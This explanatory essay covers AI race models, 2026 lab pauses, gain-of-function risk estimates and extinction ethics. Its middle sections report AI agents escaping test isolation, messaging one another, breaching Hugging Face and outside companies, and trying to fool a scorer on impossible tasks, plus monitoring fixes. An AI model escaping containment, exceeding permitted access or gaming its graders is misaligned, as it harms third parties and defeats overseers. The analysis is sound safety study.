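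They also assume at first that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, as when a company trains a model with unknown abilities, the effect of speed depends on whether running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. If the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many run at once, speed makes no difference. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That is a good reason not to slow technology as a whole, but it has little bearing on whether to slow one dangerous branch of it.

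Their first model also implies, unexpectedly, that an overhang can make a pause less harmful. If companies recover all the lost progress after a pause, the world spends some time at a lower level of technology and then returns to its old path. This reduces total risk whenever the postponed technology is more dangerous than what came before. In this model, the permanent part of a delay does the harm, which is the opposite of Belrose's concern. The result assumes that the burst of progress after the pause is not dangerous in itself.

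Gan's model includes both kinds of danger and assumes safety knowledge grows over time. In his calibration, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%, so delay usually helps. Without this learning, delay adds risk at every speed, as in the simplest growth model. The disagreement over slowing AI therefore depends heavily on how much people would learn in the extra time.

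### The pace that rivals choose

Even if everyone would be safer going slowly, each company may prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, and each company can develop at any speed up to 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes further, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

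Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it falls with its rival's, and h the typical danger of racing ahead of safety. Then

- both companies can settle on keeping pace with safety if h ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)
- both can settle on racing if h ≤ (1 − g) × α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, and above 1, constant racing is no longer stable. Between the limits, the companies may keep a safe pace or race constantly, depending on what each expects the other to do. At h = 0.9, for example, both do better if both keep pace with safety, but a leader that slows down against a rival that always races loses about 1.5% of its expected profits.

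Safety research therefore makes restraint easier if it helps safety advance faster (raising g), but can make restraint impossible if it only makes running ahead of safety less dangerous (lowering h). If h falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the example, companies that could have avoided all the danger can no longer sustain a safe pace.

Restraint is harder when a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the time before release is short enough. In a related result, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when companies each want to stop if and only if the other does, but cannot properly observe each other, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

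Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In his model, each company chooses a single speed for the whole takeoff period, so none can threaten to speed up again if a rival cheats.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
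| Three companies, with no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Racing companies go too fast because each wants to win customers from the others and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan finds that the race for customers matters more in his main case, which assumes a 75% risk at full speed. If he assumes 25% instead, the race for customers accounts for a little under half of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, if at all, and most of the benefit disappears.

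These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the value of arriving early so that racing companies choose that speed. The 69 months also require companies to devote only 0.06% of their computing power to capability research. The comparison between cases is more informative than the individual figures. In the model, a common rule does far more than one company's restraint, mainly because no company can win customers by moving ahead of the others.

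### The pauses and promises of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and according to its September post *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI promised a broader pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the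 October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes stop without a law or an agreement with its rivals, at least when its own systems are misbehaving. They provide almost no evidence about whether pausing backfires. If OpenAI recovered 80% of the progress it lost during its two-week pause, the net delay was under three days. To judge the effect of a longer pause, outsiders would need to know how much progress OpenAI regained, what its safety researchers did in the meantime, and whether rivals sped up. New models from rivals would be poor evidence, because companies decide to train them months before release. The pauses at Anthropic also don't meet Mowshowitz's test of an extended pause that seriously hurt the company, though OpenAI's shelved release comes closer.

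On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI companies should slow down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A company that expected to keep racing could easily make such statements of support too. The statements may still matter if Fudenberg and Koh's middle range describes the industry, because in that range each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

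The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and he predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The accord could still reduce the danger if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. When he raises every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power in his model, the companies respond by racing harder, a form of risk compensation, but the risk still falls from 75% to 54%.

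Amodei's essay also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators who told rivals about hidden progress would shorten the time a company could race in secret, which would make restraint easier to sustain in the middle range. But if companies consider the danger small compared with the profits, they will race no matter how well they can see each other.

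## Pathogen research and AI tests that create the danger they study

Delaying a dangerous technology helps only if people use the time to learn about it, but some ways of learning about a danger create it. To prepare for a pandemic, virologists have made flu viruses that spread more easily. AI companies tell a model to break into computers to find out whether it can. In 2014, critics of the virus experiments estimated how many deaths such work could be expected to cause. The AI tests drew much less attention until 2026, when models from four companies broke into the systems of outside organisations.

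### Making viruses more transmissible

H5N1 bird flu alarmed health officials in the early 2000s because more than 60% of the people known to have caught it died. It rarely passed from person to person, but nobody could rule out that it would evolve to do so. Two laboratories therefore looked for genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they did this by creating viruses that do not occur in nature and spread more easily in mammals. Gain-of-function research is the name for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability.

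The research was intended to give early warning. If surveillance teams knew which changes to look for, they might spot a dangerous strain in poultry or wild birds before it reached people, and governments could start work on a vaccine. But a laboratory worker might catch the virus and pass it on, or someone might use the published results to make a weapon. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity was worried enough about weapons to ask both groups to hold back their papers while it examined the question. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months.

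Few of the critics object to research on dangerous pathogens in general. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, strongly support it and think almost all of it can be done with little or no risk of a global outbreak. They make an exception for experiments that aim to create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

Others doubt the benefit. A Scientific American article written after the US government paused funding in 2014 argued that the effect of one genetic change depends on the rest of the flu genome in ways scientists barely understand. It added that existing prediction methods had never identified a strain as risky before it caused a pandemic. If so, a list of dangerous changes would be of little use to surveillance teams.

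### Deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the harm from accidents by multiplying two numbers:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of starting a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

The chance of a pandemic was estimated at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year), based on records of infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the field, quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell that gives the death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the expected deaths as 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

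The top of that range is correct, since 0.1% of 1.4 billion is 1.4 million, but the bottom is wrong, since 0.01% of 2 million is only 200. The lowest death toll was probably meant to be 20 million, which gives 2,000. A toll of 20 million also fits a companion estimate, based on different accident records, of a 0.05% to 0.6% chance per worker-year and 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths.

The companion estimate is also questionable, because these figures make one worker several times more dangerous than a whole laboratory, even though a laboratory employs several people and should be more dangerous than any one of them. The accident records are evidently inconsistent, and neither range should be taken as precise.

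Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 experiments, told Lipsitch at a meeting in December 2014 that he would rather have no numbers than ridiculous ones, but he published his own estimate the following year. Starting from the same accident data, he concluded that work like his would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated a likelihood between 3 million and 33 million times higher.

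Nearly all of this gap comes from how much Fouchier thought his special precautions reduced the chance of an infection that spreads. Multiplying the effects of several precautions can produce an enormous reduction. If each of three precautions stops all but one accident in 200, for example, the three together let through one in 8 million. Both figures rely on the same accident data, and the number of deaths in a pandemic doesn't affect either, because both are probabilities that a pandemic starts.

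But multiplying is valid only if the precautions fail independently. A badly trained worker may get several things wrong at once, and a design fault may affect more than one barrier. Suppose that once in 10,000 years some shared fault disables all the precautions, leaving a laboratory with the ordinary 0.01% risk for that year. The chance of a pandemic is then at least 1 in 100 million per year, 330 times Fouchier's figure. To defend his figure, he would have to show that such a fault happens less than once in about 3 million years, and no laboratory has records that could show this.

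Fouchier's estimate is also for his own laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for a typical one. If 99 out of every 100 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, and the other ran the ordinary 0.01% risk, the average would still be one in a million per laboratory-year, about 33,000 times his estimate. A funder deciding on a single grant could reasonably use a figure for the applicant's laboratory, if it trusted that figure, but a government deciding whether to fund the whole field needs the average.

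The accident record is mildly reassuring, but it includes too few infections to rule out a serious risk. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories handling officially listed dangerous pathogens and toxins reported 639 releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. Even if one infection in five led to further spread, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no spread in eleven cases. The record is also less relevant because many of the listed pathogens spread poorly between people, unlike the viruses at issue.

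In a later, detailed risk assessment of the field, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year that an accident in all such US research would cause a global pandemic. It judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles these figures to include misuse, then multiplies them by four, assuming that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Ten laboratories with Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident risk would have a combined chance of about 0.1% to 1%, so the later estimate is much closer to theirs than to Fouchier's.

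### How many deaths the research would have to prevent

To break even, a laboratory's research has to prevent as many deaths a year as it is expected to cause. The last column of the table compares this number with deaths from natural flu pandemics, assuming for illustration that these average 500,000 a year over the long run.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Deaths in the pandemic | Deaths to prevent per laboratory-year | Share of natural pandemic deaths |
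|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | 20 million | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million | 280% |
| Fouchier's probability, low toll | 1 in 33 billion | 20 million | 0.0006 | almost none |
| Fouchier's probability, high toll | 1 in 33 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.04 | almost none |

At the low estimate, a laboratory could break even by cutting deaths by a tenth in one of every 25 pandemics, which is demanding but not absurd. At the high estimate, no laboratory could break even, because it would have to prevent nearly three times as many deaths as natural pandemics cause. On Fouchier's figures, a laboratory would need to save only one life every 24 years, even with the higher death toll.

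Only benefits that safer research could not provide should count. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base this on the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits sufficiently offset the risks and could not be obtained more safely. If studies of strains already in circulation would provide nine-tenths of the benefit, a laboratory would have to prevent ten times as many deaths as the table shows, raising the low break-even from 2,000 to 20,000.

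### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The US government has changed its policy on this research several times. In 2014 it paused funding while it weighed the risks and benefits, in effect treating it as unknown whether the research did more good than harm. In 2017 it lifted the pause and let funding agencies approve such experiments case by case, on the view that reviewers could judge this for each one. A broader oversight policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work.

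The White House missed its deadline for the new policy. A geneticist who had briefly advised on the drafts told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the release date as 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says some research should not be done "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such an outcome can get funding after an independent body reviews it. That body is due by 18 October 2026, and most of the remaining arrangements are due by mid-January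 2027. Until they are in place, the 2025 suspension stays in force.

Under this policy, Fouchier could not get federal money for a banned experiment even if he showed that his laboratory was extremely safe. Applicants must submit a plan to reduce risk, and the plan must change the experiment so that it doesn't create the dangerous pathogen. The government has therefore sided with the critics on the kind of research they objected to most.

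The policy gives no estimate of deaths on either side, however. Under a footnote to the definition of banned research, reviewers should still weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society, so an experiment with large enough benefits might fall outside the definition. Scientists must classify their own proposals first, though the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and stopping all of it would take new legislation, according to the policy. If researchers move to private funders or other countries, the ban may reduce the risk by less than it seems to, although the United States has been one of the largest funders.

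### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

Companies that test an AI model's hacking ability usually switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public version, because they want to know what the underlying model can do. Safety then depends on keeping the test cut off from the outside world.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible. Many copies of the models worked in parallel as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company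 that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and login details, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. They believed it would check whether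 they had found the hidden text by the intended method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigation was limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous records. They also say they made some editorial decisions to help keep companies willing to invite outside investigators. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments, and they stand by their conclusions.

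OpenAI could have prevented the attack. In late May, a team there noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. It later found that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

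### One outside tester, three companies

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in tests going back to April. The tests used environments supplied by Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

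In the most serious case, a model copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to gain further access. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

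Meta announced a similar case on 5 August. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular had again mistakenly left a test connected to the internet, and that Meta's model had altered systems inside an unnamed company. Google's case became public in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test. Some press reports also connect Irregular to OpenAI's incident, but OpenAI says the test was internal and ran on its own infrastructure.

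Irregular's tests led to as many as seven breaches of outside organisations by three companies' models. Some of the breaches may have had the same victim, since Anthropic and Google both describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. The three AI companies each had their own safety procedures, but one supplier's mistake got past all of them, which shows why it is risky to multiply the chances of each precaution failing as though they were independent.

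According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it realised the company was real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a poor reason for silence, because Anthropic looked for its own breaches only because OpenAI had published, and an earlier announcement from Google might have led others to look sooner. It is unclear how early Google could have spoken, since Irregular did not notify the AI companies until late July.

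### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires its monitoring software on all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also separated risky work more strictly from the internet, and is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a breach. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers, and has asked METR to review the incidents. Both companies also suspended some training (see the previous section).

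Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side and is writing guidance on running such tests safely. But an unnamed source told CNN that tests have to become much more complex as models improve, which "creates room for some mistakes" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). If the source is right, fixing the known problems will not be enough, because each new generation of tests will bring new ones.

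### Did the tests do more good than harm?

The documented harm is limited. Several companies lost control of login details and some private data, and spent time and money on repairs. Nobody has reported deaths or lasting damage to essential services.

Anthropic calls such tests critical for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so this reason applies less directly to it. Still, a company needs to know what its internal models can do, because they can also cause harm.

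Even a small benefit could justify the tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a round of testing has a one-in-five chance of a breach that costs outsiders $50 million, and that releasing a model with inadequate safeguards would cost the world $10 billion. The expected harm from testing is $10 million, so the tests break even if they make such a release just 0.1 percentage points less likely. But if there is also one chance in 10,000 that a test causes a trillion dollars of damage, the expected harm rises to $110 million, and the tests must make the release 1.1 percentage points less likely. Almost all of the expected harm then comes from a kind of disaster that has never happened, as it does in pathogen research.

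Tests of this kind probably do more good than harm, but that doesn't excuse how the companies ran these. Better isolation and monitoring would have prevented most of the damage while still letting the companies measure the models' abilities. Anthropic's review found that six of 141,006 test runs led to a breach. That is only about one in 23,500, but even a rate that low leads to several breaches over so many runs.

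The accidents also taught people things the tests were not designed to measure. Researchers learned that hundreds of agents could divide up the work and attack a company together without instructions. Anthropic saw one of its models stop when it identified its target as real, while an older one carried on, though the company cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that such breaches prompted Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. An orderly laboratory result might have persuaded fewer people. These lessons count as a benefit in the total effect, but nobody could have relied on them beforehand, and the companies that were attacked had not agreed to take part.

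### Comparing viruses and models

The possible harm from pathogen research is far greater than anything these AI tests have done. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate works out to an average of 2,000 deaths a year for each laboratory. But the AI tests are known to have harmed specific companies, whereas nobody has shown that an enhanced virus has caused a pandemic, although the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. This does not show that the AI tests are more dangerous, because a laboratory with a 0.1% annual chance of starting a pandemic would most likely run for centuries without causing one.

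Companies can repair much of the damage from the AI breaches by replacing passwords and rebuilding servers, though they can't make stolen data secret again. By contrast, nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread around the world. This difference may shrink as AI improves. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself out of the test environment, but a more capable model that copied itself out might be very hard to remove.

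Pathogen experiments and AI tests differ most clearly in what would happen if the researchers stopped. An enhanced virus exists only because someone made it, so cancelling the experiment prevents the hazard. An AI model already exists before the test, so cancelling the test would leave the company with an equally capable model that it understands less well. The AI counterpart of the US ban on funding dangerous experiments would therefore be a limit on training such models rather than testing them.

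Containment also works better for AI tests than for virus research. A company can test a model on a network with no internet connection, though this makes the test less realistic, and can watch every action the model takes. Virologists can contain their work too, and Fouchier may be right that his laboratory did it very well. But surveillance teams can use the results only if people outside the laboratory learn which genetic changes make the virus spread, and physical safeguards cannot contain that information.

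## Preventing extinction when the future may be bad

Supporters and critics of dangerous virus research agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be a disaster. Part of the usual reason is that it would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. But nobody knows whether those lives would be good. If they would be bad enough, preventing extinction would do harm, and importance, the first of the three factors, should be negative rather than positive.

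### Pettigrew's two charities

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this worry to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and improve the lives in it. He accepts that a long happy future is much more likely than a long miserable one, but argues that preventing extinction raises the chance of both.

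He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. All other futures keep their relative odds. He measures value in years of human life lived with extraordinary happiness, so 10 billion people living that well for a billion years are worth 10^19 units. He assumes that the same number of people living in agony for as long would be as bad as this future is good.

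The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value than saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness. The Fund adds about a billion units, whereas saving the children adds about 7,000 years of life. Pettigrew objects that expected value is not the only reasonable way to choose.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Sheila, a birdwatcher in Pettigrew's paper, enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems rational to prefer the first.

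The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that permits this preference. It gives each outcome a weight that depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of u × [R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)]

Here u is the value of the outcome, and R describes the person's attitude to risk, rising from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the rule gives ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x^k with k above 1, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. With k = 1.5, Sheila gives the 100 species a weight of 0.5^1.5, or 0.35, so the gamble is worth 35 to her and she takes the certain 49.

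In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) consider a planet whose civilisation has a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. The expected value is 40. With the risk weighting R(x) = x², utopia gets a weight of 0.49 and dystopia 0.51, so the gamble is worth −2, slightly less than extinction, which is worth 0.

In Pettigrew's model the chances are far smaller. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows what happens to them when k is 1.5.

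| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth of the weight. The Happy Future Fund now makes things worse by about 9 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation makes them better by the same amount. The ranking reverses once k passes about 1.41.

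Pettigrew calls this degree of aversion moderate, which is true for Sheila's choice but much less so for tiny probabilities. Someone with k = 1.5 would rather see four new species for certain than take a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing 100 million. Most of the reversal comes from this steep discount on the happy future, since the miserable future's weight is only 1.5 times its probability.

Other risk functions don't have this effect. With R(x) = 0.4x + 0.6x², Sheila also values her gamble at 35 species, so she seems just as cautious as before. But the long happy future now gets 25 times the weight of the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund is best again. The conclusion depends on how people treat chances of one in 100,000, and we can learn very little about that from their ordinary choices.

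### Choosing on behalf of others

Pettigrew also has a stronger argument, which applies even to donors who don't mind risk. In his example, a lead climber is roped to seven others, can't consult them, and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone who exposes others to a risk of harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who isn't might have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

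Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue instead that the climber has a duty because she should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitude to risk. They also point out that today's choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will face a gamble between a very good and a very bad life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will have a safe, satisfactory life and grow up bold. Either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child it produces, since the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours the gamble. The attitudes of future people therefore can't guide the choice.

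### Rejecting the conclusion or the rule

Even someone who accepts Buchak's rule and the risk function x^1.5 need not favour extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that a person who mainly fears a long miserable future should work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Replacing a given chance of misery with the same chance of a happy or middling future is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that extinction would realistically come through war, engineered disease or runaway technology, not painlessly and voluntarily. These routes could leave survivors in the kind of world that extinction was meant to prevent.

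In Pettigrew's own tests, the result depends heavily on the charities' methods. If both charities also improve the quality of whatever future occurs, a small improvement is enough for the Happy Future Fund to overtake its rival at k = 1.5, though more cautious people need a larger one. The Happy Future Fund also wins if art, science and other achievements make the happy future about three times as valuable as its pleasures alone would make it.

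Others see the conclusion as a reason to reject the rule. As Pettigrew acknowledges in an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), they think ending humanity can never be right, so a theory that recommends it must be mistaken. Testing moral theories against firm judgements about cases is common and respectable, but longtermists are badly placed to do it, because they ask others to accept unintuitive conclusions drawn from tiny probabilities.

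Some objections to the rule don't rely on the conclusion. Suppose Sheila must choose twice, and the early migration that would spoil her first gamble guarantees that her second succeeds. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98 species, but gambling both times would have given her 100 for certain. Pettigrew answers that if she knows both choices are coming, she can plan ahead and take the 100. If she doesn't know, he argues, the loss doesn't prove she is irrational, because people who maximise expected value can also accept a pair of bets that is sure to lose if they learn something between the two bets.

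Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a harder case, in which a second planet will share the fate of the planet with a 30% chance of dystopia. Humanity, following the rule, will end life on its own planet either now or after waiting for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end the gamble on the other planet too. With R(x) = x², acting now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Under the rule, humanity therefore shouldn't wait for the power to prevent a risk that the same rule makes unacceptable. This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule. Pettigrew doesn't endorse his own conclusion either, and says he doesn't know what to make of it.

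### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for survival

Pettigrew simply assumes that the happy future is much more likely than the miserable one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, try to support a similar judgement. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues reply with reasons why the value of reducing extinction risk could be negative, and also recommend a critique by Anthony DiGiovanni. Critics of the case for preventing extinction object to both its ethics and its predictions about future civilisations. They mostly argue that the benefit of preventing extinction is too uncertain for it to deserve priority over preventing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), not that preventing extinction is harmful.

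The ethical premise is that welfare adds up across all beings, so creating a happy being is good just as creating a miserable one is bad. Many people reject this. Some think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and others think that nobody loses anything if a happy person never exists. On these views, miserable futures count in full and happy ones count for little, even without a special attitude to risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people who hold strong versions of these views will see the spread of life as bad in itself.

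They expect nearly all future beings to live in scenarios where humanity or its successors settle space, so they ask what would happen if today's world expanded. Most people seem content with their lives. The lives of factory-farmed animals are probably bad on average, and those of wild animals may be too. In their model, total welfare is positive if each animal is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

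Because this result is fragile, they rely more on an argument about what future decision-makers will want. People with more knowledge and time to reflect may come to share the values we would hold after reflection. If not, they will probably care about things we are indifferent to, since there are far more ways to differ from us than to want the exact opposite. Powerful people will therefore create good things on purpose more often than bad ones.

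The argument's weak point is that great suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. Factory farming exists because people want meat. Future societies might create enormous numbers of conscious digital workers without considering how the work feels to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that such side-effects could outweigh the intended good. They reply that even a little concern for digital workers would greatly reduce their suffering, and that beings designed to be happy would contain far more happiness per unit of resources than workers designed for other tasks would contain suffering. But beings designed to suffer would produce suffering just as efficiently, and someone might create them out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. If the premise is true, the powerful will probably live well, but this is much less certain for the powerless, who may greatly outnumber them.

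People often add that survival keeps options open, because wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if that would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because descendants who would stop for moral reasons are the least likely to do harm, while cruel or indifferent ones would carry on. With a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, they find that the option adds only 0.07.

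They also argue that if humans disappear, aliens, a later species on Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead and do worse. This should make pessimists favour survival more, but only if a replacement is likely. Suppose that human settlement would be worth −1 and a replacement's −2. With a one-in-ten chance of a replacement, extinction has an expected value of −0.2, which is still better than survival's −1. The related suggestion that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere is highly speculative, as they acknowledge.

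The side benefits of work against extinction are the part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case most likely to persuade a pessimist. Most of this work also prevents smaller catastrophes, after which the survivors might rush to develop dangerous technology or adopt harsher values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes is worth half as much in the long run as preventing extinction itself. The work often promotes peace and cooperation too. These benefits count in favour of actual projects such as disease surveillance and arms control, though a critic can reply that they are reasons to work on peace and cooperation directly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that even the most sceptical moral view should find such projects roughly neutral.

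### Near misses in AI alignment

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for AI. They think preventing extinction by a misaligned AI is probably good even on that sceptic's view, because the AI would go on to settle space with no concern for anyone's welfare. The near-miss argument is an objection to this.

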